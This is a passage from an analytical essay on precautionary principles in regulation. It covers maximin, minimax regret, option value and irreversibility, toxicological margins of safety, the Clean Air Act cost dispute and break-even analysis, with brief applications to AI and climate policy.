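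He rejects the objection because the example includes probabilities, and maximin was proposed for cases without them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are clear. Someone could readily accept a danger with a known one-in-a-million probability and still be pessimistic about one whose probability is unknown.

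But Sunstein concedes that the economists' objection to maximin holds when the uncertainty is bounded. Suppose the chance of a disaster is known to lie between 0.02% and 0.05%. A strict follower of maximin would ignore how small even the higher figure is. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is at most $5 million, and it would be odd to spend $1 billion to prevent it.

A milder rule, gamma-maximin, avoids this by calculating each option's expected value under the least favourable probabilities in the range and choosing the option with the highest result. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts it among the formal versions of precaution. It is less protective than it may sound. A forum post called *Knightian uncertainty* describes an agent that follows this kind of rule and takes a gamble that loses $1,000 99% of the time, because it assumes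 that it faces the worse of two boxes and the gamble has the higher expected value in that box. People who follow the rule are pessimistic about unknown odds but treat known odds in the ordinary way.

### Do unknown probabilities exist?

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman rejected Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and followed the statistician Leonard Savage in treating people as if they had a numerical probability for every conceivable event. On this view a probability is a degree of belief, and people reveal it by their choices. Someone who would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a government falls this year gives that event a probability of about 30%. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had such probabilities.

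Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal subjective probabilities. He says an observer could even calculate them for his two Labradors from their decisions about cars and strangers. But Knight was talking about objective probabilities, and Sunstein thinks both people and dogs can lack those. In an example he quotes from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could probably be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on it.

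To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Savage's conditions make a person's beliefs consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Two people who meet those conditions could put the chance of the same disaster at 1% and 60%. A regulator who has to defend a ban in public needs a reason to prefer one figure to the other. Rawls similarly says that scepticism about probabilities is especially reasonable when a decision has to be justified to other people.

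Choices also may not always reveal a single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem that can be posed with the urn of 250 balls. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 125 blue and 125 green balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. If they thought the chance of drawing blue from the unknown urn was below 50%, they should prefer that urn when green wins, but they don't. Savage's followers say these people are making a mistake, while others think they are responding sensibly to a lack of information.

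Still, the regulator has to decide. Spending $1 billion to prevent a possible $10 billion loss makes sense in expected-value terms only if the chance of the loss is at least 10%. It seems better to state that figure, so that others can criticise it, than to leave it implicit in the decision. This is the best argument on Savage's side, and a good reason to ask regulators for their estimates even if the estimates are poor.

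The principle of insufficient reason says to treat outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about them. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary. It also doesn't provide a neutral starting figure, because the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. The chance of disaster is 50% if the possible outcomes are disaster and no disaster, but 75% if they are war, epidemic, industrial accident and no disaster. Sunstein thinks estimates of the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years lack grounds in the same way.

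### How often are probabilities missing?

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators of food safety, workplace safety and air pollution see many similar cases and can use past frequencies. For less familiar threats, they can often give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%. If so, Gardiner's argument applies only to exotic cases. Sunstein more or less accepts this, but adds that exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them".

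I agree with him that rarity is no reason to ignore these cases, since they may include some of the worst dangers. Regulators also have no standard alternative to maximin. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule-making since 1981, but that decision science has no consensus method for catastrophes with unknown probabilities. The more important lesson of the objection is that regulators should look for a range before they declare the probability unknown, because even an imprecise range, such as 1% to 5%, rules out most probabilities.

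### What people choose

Evidence about how people choose can't show whether maximin is rational, because most people could be wrong. Sunstein says we may learn little about what rationality requires from work based on practices or intuitions. He also mentions some survey evidence that people follow the principle of insufficient reason, treating unknown probabilities as equal. Anyone who does that has turned the problem into one of risk, so their answer is weak evidence about maximin. Formal work hasn't settled the matter either. Theorists have tested maximin against various axioms of rational choice but haven't ruled it out.

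Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran experiments on how people want to distribute income and other goods. Most participants wanted the highest average subject to a floor that nobody would fall below, rather than simply the highest average or Rawls's rule of favouring the worst off. Sunstein thinks people might sensibly treat dangers in the same way, guarding against the very worst outcomes and otherwise trying to do well on average. The experiments are only indirect evidence for this, since distributing income is a different problem from facing an unknown danger.

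### How much worse, and what is lost?

Sunstein proposes asking two questions before using maximin. How bad is the worst case compared with the other bad outcomes? And what would people lose by avoiding it? Regulators can often answer both roughly, even when they have no probabilities.

Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first. But if the numbers measure how much the outcomes matter, this means giving up a possible extra gain of 5 to avoid a possible extra loss of 1. If both options turn out well or badly in the same circumstances, the first has the higher expected value only when the bad circumstances are more than 83% likely. Maximin would look much better if the difference between −5 and −6 were a matter of life and death, but then 1 would be too small a number for that difference.

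Sunstein gives a similar example of a new technology that, compared with a ban, might produce net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires the ban. This is probably a mistake even if the probabilities are unknown, because the ban would have a higher expected value only if the chance of the loss were above 99.5%.

The costs also add up when there are many threats. Sunstein imagines a society facing several hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and an equal number that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities of up to 90%. It could eliminate any of them at a high price. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the harms that were very likely to happen.

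In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) had already called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but allowed that it could be attractive under four conditions. Maximin is hardly needed under two of them, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support eliminating worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, or very improbable but bad enough to have a large expected cost.

Another condition is that the harm has fat tails, which he describes as very bad outcomes being more probable than merely bad ones. This description is unusual because extreme outcomes are still rarer than moderate ones in most fat-tailed distributions. If regulators know the distribution, they can include the extreme outcomes in their calculations and don't need maximin.

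Maximin therefore adds something only under Knightian uncertainty. Even there, Sunstein warns against precautions that are very costly or that sacrifice very large gains. He is particularly concerned about losing "miracles", the extremely good outcomes that a new technology might make possible. If an unknown chance of catastrophe deserves attention, an unknown chance of an equally large benefit seems to deserve it too.

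He concludes in the 2024 article that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. If people take too many precautions as a result, he writes, "so be it". This doesn't fit very well with his second question, because whether too many precautions are acceptable depends on what is lost by taking them, and his own examples show that the loss can be large.

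### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a rival rule that takes lost benefits into account from the start. The regret of an outcome is how far it falls short of the best outcome that any option would have given in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the cautious option yields 10 or −5 and the other yields 15 or −6, their largest regrets are 5 and 1 respectively, so minimax regret favours the second option, which maximin rejects.

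The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would help. The treatment might save the lake, the lake might recover without it, or the lake might die either way. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the harm iron acetate would do to land animals that drink the water has a value of −5.

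| Option | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the treatment could harm the animals without saving the lake. Minimax regret favours the treatment, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved would be the bigger mistake. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up. They also point out that it can support a precaution that might not work, if the damage from not taking it would be large enough.

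I find minimax regret more sensible in the lake example, but it too has an awkward feature. Adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it favours. Suppose someone proposes a drastic new treatment with a value of −2 if the lake would otherwise die whatever anyone did, and −20 in the other two situations. Its largest regret is 20, so the rule rejects it. But having it available raises the largest regret of adding iron acetate to 15 and that of doing nothing to 10, so the rule now favours doing nothing. Maximin favours doing nothing with or without the new treatment.

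Minimax regret also requires numbers for how bad the outcomes are, while maximin requires only a ranking. The two rules often lead to the same choice about catastrophes, because failing to prevent one usually causes the largest regret by far. They are more likely to lead to different choices when a precaution might fail or cause harm itself.

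## What does irreversibility add?

Maximin and minimax regret both treat a decision as a one-time choice. In practice, people can often delay a decision until they know more, unless they have already taken an irreversible step. An irreversible-harm principle is a precautionary principle for these situations. It is based on the idea, from the economics of conservation, that keeping options open is valuable when a harm can't be undone.

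### The redwoods and the ring road

Two papers from 1974 contain the main result. In one of them, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher imagine authorities who must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Logging would destroy the forest permanently, but a preserved forest could still be logged later. If the authorities don't yet know what each use is worth, waiting to find out can be the better choice. They should subtract an amount from the expected benefits of logging to account for the options it would close.

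*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied a ring highway around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. Planners commonly replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then compare the totals. Henry proved that this method leads even risk-neutral planners, who care only about average results, to make irreversible decisions too often. The argument for waiting therefore depends on the chance of learning something that would change the decision, not on any special fear of bad outcomes.

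Option value is the value of postponing an irreversible step until people know more. The name comes from finance, where an investor can pay for the right to buy a share at $50 in six months. If the share is then worth less than $50, the investor doesn't use the right and loses only what they paid for it. Sunstein (2008) builds his irreversible-harm principle on this idea in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Under this principle, regulators who are unsure of the timing, size or likelihood of an irreversible loss should be willing to pay a premium to stay flexible.

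Sunstein quotes three conditions from a later paper by Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author:

- The future costs and benefits of the alternatives are uncertain.
- The uncertainty is likely to shrink or disappear as time passes.
- At least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

When all three conditions hold, the reversible alternatives deserve some extra weight. None of the conditions requires the harm to be catastrophic, so the principle also covers harms much too small to fall under a catastrophic-harm principle.

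### What waiting is worth

Suppose an act yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 50% chance that it also does harm of 36 in the second. At the start of the second period, people learn whether the act is harmful, even if no one has acted yet.

| Plan | If harmless | If harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 20 | −16 | 2 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
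| Wait, then act only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Act now, and undo the act if harmful | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Waiting is worth 5, because it gives up the first period's benefit but avoids all of the harm. Acting now is worth 2, so someone who compared it only with never acting, which is worth 0, would act now and miss the better option. If people could undo the act once they knew it was harmful, acting now would be worth 15, and waiting would only lose the first period's benefit of 10.

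Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain more exactly where the value comes from. They compare what new information is worth to someone who has stayed flexible with what it is worth to someone who hasn't. In the example, the information is worth 5 to a person who has waited. Without it, that person would do nothing in the second period and get 0, because acting then would lose 8 on average. The information is worth nothing to a person who has already acted and can't go back. The option value is the difference, 5, which is more than the 2 that acting now seemed to offer.

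Waiting also means giving up the first period's benefit. If that benefit were 15 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 7 even if the act could not be undone, and waiting would still be worth 5. The act is as irreversible as before, but waiting now gives up more than the information is worth. Fisher argues more generally in *Reflections on Irreversibility* (2000) that irreversibility changes the balance of costs and benefits, but that people should still take some irreversible decisions.

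All of these averages use a probability, which may not be available for the worst threats, but a rough range can be enough. With the original figures, waiting is better than acting now if the chance of harm is above about 38%. If the harm were 3,600 instead of 36, waiting would be better at any chance above about 0.28%. In this example, waiting is no worse than a permanent ban at any probability, because people who wait can still refuse later. Option value is therefore an argument against permanent bans as well as against haste.

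### What counts as irreversible?

When Fisher and the economist John Krutilla first argued in the 1970s that irreversibility mattered, some critics objected that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Others objected that nothing is, because with enough money and skill people can reverse any decision or find a substitute for what they have lost.

The first objection has some merit. Sunstein gives the example of a couple who spend July in Greece and can never spend that July anywhere else. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, as doing a particular thing at a particular time, and so is waiting. A principle that covered every such loss would forbid both acting and waiting, which is the paralysis objection again. So anyone who uses the principle has to name a lasting change for the worse, such as the loss of a forest, and show that it is large enough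 to matter.

Fisher answers the other objection with the example of a dam. Demolishing a dam does not restore the valley, because sediment has built up behind the dam and the banks may have slid into the reservoir as the water level fell.

In this everyday sense, a harm is irreversible if restoration is impossible or extremely costly on a timescale that matters, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. In the worked example, if undoing a harmful act cost 20, acting now would be worth 5, the same as waiting. Acting now would be better than waiting if the cost were lower, and worse if it were higher. AI releases also vary in how reversible they are, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published parameters. Permanence also matters mainly because it makes a harm bigger. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but the harm is too small to need a special principle. Sunstein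 concludes that, on this reading, the irreversible-harm principle is part of a principle about catastrophic or at least significant harm.

Economists usually use "irreversible" in a narrower sense, to describe sunk costs, meaning spending that nobody can recover. Money spent on advertising is sunk, unlike money in a bank account. A company that makes a sunk investment also gives up the chance to wait for better information, and should count that loss as part of the investment's cost. The value of keeping that chance is called option value, and Sunstein thinks this sense of irreversibility gives the principle a distinctive role.

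A third meaning is the loss of something unique. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger mean that nothing else, including money, could take its place. Fisher describes the dispute over damming the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon, whose walls record two billion years of natural history. Generating the same electricity from coal or oil would also use up fuel forever, but another deposit could replace that fuel, while nothing could replace the canyon. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that even when some remedy is possible, outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

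People will pay only so much to save a species or visit a beach, so unique things are not infinitely valuable. Uniqueness explains why a loss feels different from a cost, but a regulator can't use it to decide how much to spend, and Sunstein admits that it is hard to turn into a rule. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the discussion to public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics. Sunstein's earlier paper applies option value to climate change and uniqueness to the extinction of species. Human extinction would be irreversible in both the everyday and the uniqueness sense. Option value can still be a reason to avoid steps that might lead to extinction, but it would not apply afterwards, because nobody would be left to use what they had learned.

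Some steps that are physically easy to undo are hard to undo in practice. American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they commit to it. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that courts should take seriously the risk of letting work start without a proper study, because officials are much less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have only begun. A regulator who relies on being able to stop something later should therefore consider whether anyone will still be willing to stop it once it is under way.

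### Precautions close options too

The biggest difficulty for the principle is that precautions can be irreversible too, so the problem is often, in Sunstein's words, one of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A factory that installs equipment to reduce pollution can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. A country that burns less coal may build nuclear plants, which bring permanent dangers of their own. Sunstein mentions disputes over logging roads, where a court order closing a road to protect a forest could also keep out the crews removing diseased trees and let the infection spread.

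Doing nothing can also be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann consider a lake that is filling with nutrients from sewage. If the authorities treat the sewage and later learn that the lake was not in danger, they can stop. If they don't treat it, a less desirable fish may replace the trout, and cleaning the water later might not bring the trout back. Stopping treatment wouldn't recover the money spent on a plant, but resuming pollution would still be far easier than restoring the trout.

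The climate debate shows how hard the comparison can be. Richard Posner, another American judge, argued for early cuts in emissions because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. He thought modest cuts now would buy an option to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost. A policy brief from the Pew Center (2002), an American climate research group, likewise treated unnecessary investment as a lesser risk than irreversible damage to the environment. But some economists used the same theory to argue for smaller investments in cutting emissions. They thought it was better to wait, because the money could not be recovered if warming turned out to be mild.

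Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, gives an example in which either cutting emissions now or waiting can be better, depending on how much of the gas stays in the atmosphere. A society can spend 6% of its GDP to cut emissions by 80% now, and can make the same choice again in 40 years. By then it will know whether the accumulated gas does serious damage or none, which are equally likely. If half of today's emissions leave the atmosphere in the meantime, cutting now reduces the expected later loss by 4.5% of GDP, which is less than the cost, so it is better to wait. If none of the gas leaves, cutting now saves 7.5% of GDP and is worth the money. At a cost of 8% of GDP instead of 6%, cutting now and waiting are about equally good.

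The prospect of learning makes very little difference in this example. Suppose the society would never find out how harmful the gas was. Cutting now would still save 4.5% of GDP if half of the gas disappeared and a little over 7% if none did, so the right choices would be the same. Irreversibility makes cutting now the better choice in the second case, mainly because gas that never disappears does more damage and only slightly because of option value.

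More detailed models also disagreed. Fisher describes a 1996 simulation in which Charles Kolstad found that sunk investment significantly affected the best policy, but the persistence of emissions did not. A society that had emitted too much could compensate by cutting a bit more later, and it never wanted to take gas back out of the air. Fisher and Urvashi Narain changed one important assumption, letting the chance of catastrophe rise with the amount of gas in the atmosphere, and found that persistence mattered more and sunk investment less. Fisher thinks this assumption is closer to physical reality but accepts that the policy conclusions are quite sensitive to the choice of model.

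The disagreement seems to be about facts that option theory takes as given, above all whether later efforts can make up for earlier mistakes. There is less reason to hurry if they can, but the case for early action is much stronger if the danger rises sharply past some point and nobody can get back below it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that option theory's case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept uneven consumption over time.

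Even when keeping options open is worth the cost, Sunstein points out that the cost can fall on the people least able to afford it, as when poor countries have to give up cheap energy. He also notes that flexibility is sometimes bad. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to make a bad choice when he heard the Sirens. Regulators who expect to give in to lobbying or to think only of the short term might do better with a fixed limit than with the freedom to decide again each year.

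### When waiting teaches nothing

The argument for waiting depends on Fisher's second condition, the prospect of learning. Suppose that, in the original example, nobody will learn anything before the second period. Acting in that period would lose 8 on average, so people who had waited would never act, and waiting would be worth 0. Acting now would still be worth 2, so it would be better than waiting, even though the act is completely irreversible.

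Weak information may not be enough either. Suppose a test becomes available in the second period that never raises a false alarm but misses some harmful acts. If it caught half of them, a clean result would still leave a one-in-three chance of harm, and going ahead would lose 2 on average, so the test would be useless for this decision. It would have to catch about 77% of harmful acts before waiting was better than acting now.

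More research does not always reduce uncertainty quickly. According to Pindyck, scientists became less certain between 2007 and 2014 about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Policymakers who waited those seven years would have learned little about that question, though Pindyck expects understanding to improve considerably over two decades.

The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann assume that it arrives with time or from a separate research programme, regardless of what people decide to do. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the risks of technologies such as generative AI over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers the case where people can discover the harms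 only by using the technology, so delaying adoption postpones the learning as well as the harm.

In a simple example of his model, a technology in full use yields 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 25 in each. The average gain per period is therefore zero. If people can withdraw the technology, they should still adopt it fully at once. They gain nothing on average in the first period, but they learn whether it is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is safe and they can keep it for another gain of 10, so the plan is worth 6 on average.

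If people can't withdraw the technology, adopting it fully is worth nothing on average, but adopting it partially can still make sense. In Gans's model, using the technology at half scale gives people a 50% chance of noticing any harm. Expanding only if they notice none is worth 1.5. So even an irreversible technology may be worth trying on a small scale, if the trial is informative and its damage stays small.

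A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, during which developers and independent experts would work on shared safety protocols. Its case for delay thus depended on the research done during the pause. Gans would want policies that ensure such learning takes place. A pause would have little option value if the important dangers appeared only in the more powerful systems that nobody was allowed to train.

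Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and threats to cybersecurity, which people can notice and then try to limit. Learning through use is much less attractive if the first clear sign of harm could be the catastrophe itself. If smaller trials and laboratory research couldn't reveal the danger either, neither waiting nor going ahead would provide useful information in time. Option value then gives no reason to prefer either, and the decision depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much people would lose by never going ahead.

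## How do costs and margins of safety enter?

The losses from a precaution can matter at three points in a narrowed principle: deciding whether the principle applies, choosing between precautions, and setting a ceiling on spending. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, considers these losses at all three points in the Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

### Where cost can count

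Cost is part of the trigger if the principle applies only when a precaution is affordable. Sunstein endorses the Anti-Catastrophe Principle "at least when" the costs are not huge and the money isn't needed for more pressing problems. He would drop Gardiner's condition that people care little about what they give up, because he thinks it is too strict. But if two threats are equally grave and one is much more expensive to avert, a principle with a cost test may, oddly, cover only the one that is cheaper to avert. The other is left to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can't deal with it because the probabilities are missing.

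Using cost to choose among precautions is much less controversial. If two measures would remove the same threat equally well, one for $3 billion and the other for $5 billion, regulators should take the cheaper one, and they don't need any probabilities to make that choice. Steel includes a similar requirement, which he calls efficiency, in his own principle.

An upper limit on the cost of precautions is harder to set. Sunstein imagines that nations could end the catastrophic dangers of global warming if each paid $2 million into a fund, and says this would surely be acceptable. He then supposes that the only remedy is to halve living standards worldwide. Under maximin, the world should still do this, but he doubts that it would be reasonable. He would want evidence that the catastrophe had a demonstrable and "not-so-low" probability before accepting that loss, and until then he would prefer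 cheaper steps and more research.

With about 200 nations, the fund would hold $400 million, while half of the world's annual income is now more than $50 trillion. Sunstein does not say where the ceiling lies between these figures. He also asks for a probability once the price is high enough, although the principle was meant for cases where nobody knows the probability.

### What "cost-effective" means

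International agreements leave some doubt about how cost should enter a precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration bars using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but only for "cost-effective measures". The United Nations climate convention, which Sunstein also quotes in his 2008 paper on irreversible harm, has a similar clause but adds that policies should achieve global benefits "at the lowest possible cost".

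In both the climate convention and Rio, "cost-effective" is best read as economists use it, to mean the cheapest way to reach a given goal, whether or not the goal is worth reaching. The convention's wording fits this meaning, so its clause is about choosing among precautions. Rio's wording also allows the common everyday meaning, "worth the price". But a government that read Rio that way could refuse to act until someone had shown that a measure's benefits exceeded its cost. Nobody can show that while the science is unsettled, so uncertainty would again be an excuse for delay, and Rio was written to remove that excuse.

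### Margins of safety

Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* relies on margins of safety for dangers that are worrying but not catastrophic. A margin of safety is a deliberate gap between the permitted level of something and the level thought to be harmful.

A margin of safety limits an activity without banning it, and regulators can correct it later, for example by lowering the limit if people fall ill below it. That makes margins well suited to moderate harms but less suited to a catastrophe that might leave no chance for correction. Sunstein isn't entirely consistent about this, since his essay on cost-benefit analysis recommends "a large margin of safety" for catastrophes of unknown probability. He seems to mean generous precautions in general, though, and not a gap on a particular scale.

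Toxicologists have the most explicit method for computing a margin of safety. They give groups of animals different doses of a chemical and look for the highest dose that causes no visible harm. Suppose this is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The permitted dose is then 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 30 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult.

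These divisors are called uncertainty factors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as precautionary defaults, assumptions that regulators use until they have better information. Regulators can divide by 100 without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats.

The two tens were a rule of thumb in the 1950s, based on a few comparisons, and later evidence supports them fairly well. Small animals usually clear chemicals from their bodies faster than people do, relative to their weight. Under a common scaling rule, a 250-gram rat clears them about four times as fast as a 70-kilogram person. That explains a factor of four in the first ten and leaves a factor of 2.5 in case human tissue is also more sensitive. A 30-gram mouse clears them about seven times as fast, which leaves only 1.4. Studies of how differently people absorb, break down and respond to drugs support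 the other ten. It covers most people for most substances, but newborns and people with unusual genes can fall outside it.

Part of the margin may also correct for error in the starting figure. If a dose harms 5% of animals, a group of 20 will show no harm about 36% of the time, and researchers could mistake that dose for one with no effect.

This calculation does not include cost. That is reasonable for a food colouring, which people can do without, but a hundredfold margin would rule out many medicines because their useful doses are much closer to the harmful ones. For medicines, regulators weigh the benefits against the dangers. A fixed margin works best when people lose little by staying well below the harmful level, which is similar to Gardiner's condition that decision-makers care little for gains.

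A margin also needs a measurable scale, such as dose, on which less exposure means less harm. It is much less clear what a hundredfold margin against the escape of a dangerous virus from a laboratory would be. If the laboratory did a hundredth as many experiments, an escape would become less likely, but a single escape could be as bad as before. Researchers also have to observe where harm begins, which they can do with rats but not with global catastrophes. Safety margins in AI rules face the same difficulty.

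### Clean air and the cost of compliance

The US Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set national limits on common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In testimony to Congress, Walke (2025) quoted a 1998 appeals court ruling that the margin must cover harms that research "has not yet uncovered" as well as known ones.

Business groups and several states argued that the agency should also consider what the limits would cost. They said a very strict limit could damage health by closing whole industries and impoverishing the people who depended on them. All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001) that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets the limits. It has to find the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, then set the limit below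 that to provide a margin of safety.

Justice Antonin Scalia accepted in his opinion that compliance costs can harm health. But Congress had expressly addressed costs in other parts of the Act, and he thought it implausible that it would grant such a large power through modest words like "adequate margin". The states can consider cost when deciding which polluters must cut emissions and by how much, and the agency can consider it, within limits, when setting deadlines. So the law allows cost to affect the choice and timing of precautions but not the target. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, agreed with the Court's reading of this provision but noted that agencies may generally consider costs unless Congress has said otherwise.

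Justice Stephen Breyer gave a practical reason for leaving cost out. Congress wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and nobody can estimate the price of technology that doesn't exist yet. In 1970 a senator warned that a required 90% cut in car emissions could force the industry out of existence. Manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter, which helped cut emissions substantially without the disaster opponents feared.

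The method is harder to apply to ozone and fine particles, which may do some harm at any concentration above zero. If so, there is no harmless level from which to subtract a margin. Breyer answered that "safe" does not mean free of risk. People call football equipment safe although it carries a risk they would never accept in drinking water, and the agency can use the same kind of judgement. It can also count a rule's effects on health, such as harm from the extra ultraviolet light that may get through when there is less ozone. This is sensible, but it is hard to see how officials could decide which small risks are acceptable without considering what it would take to remove them. The Court said that proof that the agency had secretly considered cost would be grounds for striking down a limit.

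Whether the EPA must consider costs is still in dispute. In 2024 the agency lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Utility Dive reports that in November 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked an appeals court to strike down the rule, partly because the agency had not considered costs when it set the limit. The court unanimously upheld the rule in June 2026 (Vargas, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, 2026). Business groups and 25 states then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the agency must consider costs at least when it changes a limit outside the normal five-year review (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*, 2026).

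A bill in Congress suggests a compromise. It would let the agency consider whether a limit is likely to be attainable, but only when choosing among limits that all provide an adequate margin of safety (Baker Botts, *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*, 2026).

### Break-even analysis

When regulators can't compute a margin, they may still be able to use break-even analysis, which means working out how likely or how large a precaution's benefit must be to cover its cost. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which figures in that range are more likely, but the regulation should go ahead because even the lowest benefit is $50 million more than the cost.

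The same reasoning can count against a precaution. If a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits of $600 million to $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities are.

If the benefits of the $100 million regulation could instead be as low as $50 million, the regulation could lose as much as $50 million or gain as much as $4.9 billion. If only these two extremes were possible, it would pay for itself on average when the chance of the higher benefit was above about 1%. For regulators who don't know whether the chance is above 1%, the method doesn't settle whether to regulate, but it leaves them with a much narrower question than estimating the probability itself.

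The dispute over arsenic in drinking water was a real case of this kind. In his essay on cost-benefit analysis, Sunstein says the evidence allowed estimates that the stricter limit would prevent from 6 to 110 deaths a year. At the agency's value of $6.1 million per life, the benefit was between $37 million and $671 million a year. If the cost was $200 million a year, the limit had to prevent about 33 deaths a year to pay for itself.

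The agency estimated that the limit would prevent about 25 deaths and a similar number of non-fatal cancers. Preventing the deaths would be worth about $153 million, so the limit would pay for itself only if preventing a non-fatal cancer was worth at least $1.9 million. Break-even analysis showed which figures the two sides needed to argue about, though it could not settle whether to adopt the limit.

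The method fails when the range is too wide. If a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, comparing the extremes favours neither allowing nor banning it.

### Is this just cost-benefit analysis?

A precautionary principle that calls for considering probabilities where they exist, finding the cheapest measure and limiting spending can seem to be cost-benefit analysis under another name. R. B. Stewart argues in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty* that regulators should reject the strong precautionary principle but still account for people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include both, which seems to leave little for a separate principle to add.

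The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more specific version of the objection, made by the philosopher Greg Bognar. He compared Gardiner's principle with a rule that treats outcomes of unknown probability as equally likely and then maximises expected utility. He concluded that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary, because the two rules agree wherever it applies and the utilitarian rule also covers other cases.

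One reply is that Bognar's rule is an example of what Sven Ove Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy, which is treating real life as if it were a casino with known odds. How strong this reply is depends on how much people give up by taking the precaution. Under Gardiner's conditions, they give up little that they care about and the disaster is unacceptable, so it hardly matters whether the assumed chance of disaster is 50% or 25%, and Bognar may well be right about those cases.

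But suppose a precaution costs $30 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the assumed chance of disaster is 50%, but not if it is 25%. The advice Bognar's rule gives then depends on how people happen to list the outcomes, as with any use of the principle of insufficient reason, so the rule can't replace a principle that accepts significant costs.

Another reply in the encyclopedia is that ordinary risk management permits precaution but does not require it, and tends to neglect it in practice. This is partly a complaint about bad practice, which better cost-benefit analysis could fix. The reply is more convincing when the analysis is inconclusive, because regulators then need a default rule.

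A $12 billion precaution that removes the earlier threat to 10 million lives would break even if the threat had a 1 in 5,000 chance of occurring. The actual chance could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, so cost-benefit analysis alone can't settle whether the precaution is worthwhile. A catastrophic-harm principle can still recommend it, provided the threat is credible and the precaution doesn't create a comparable danger.

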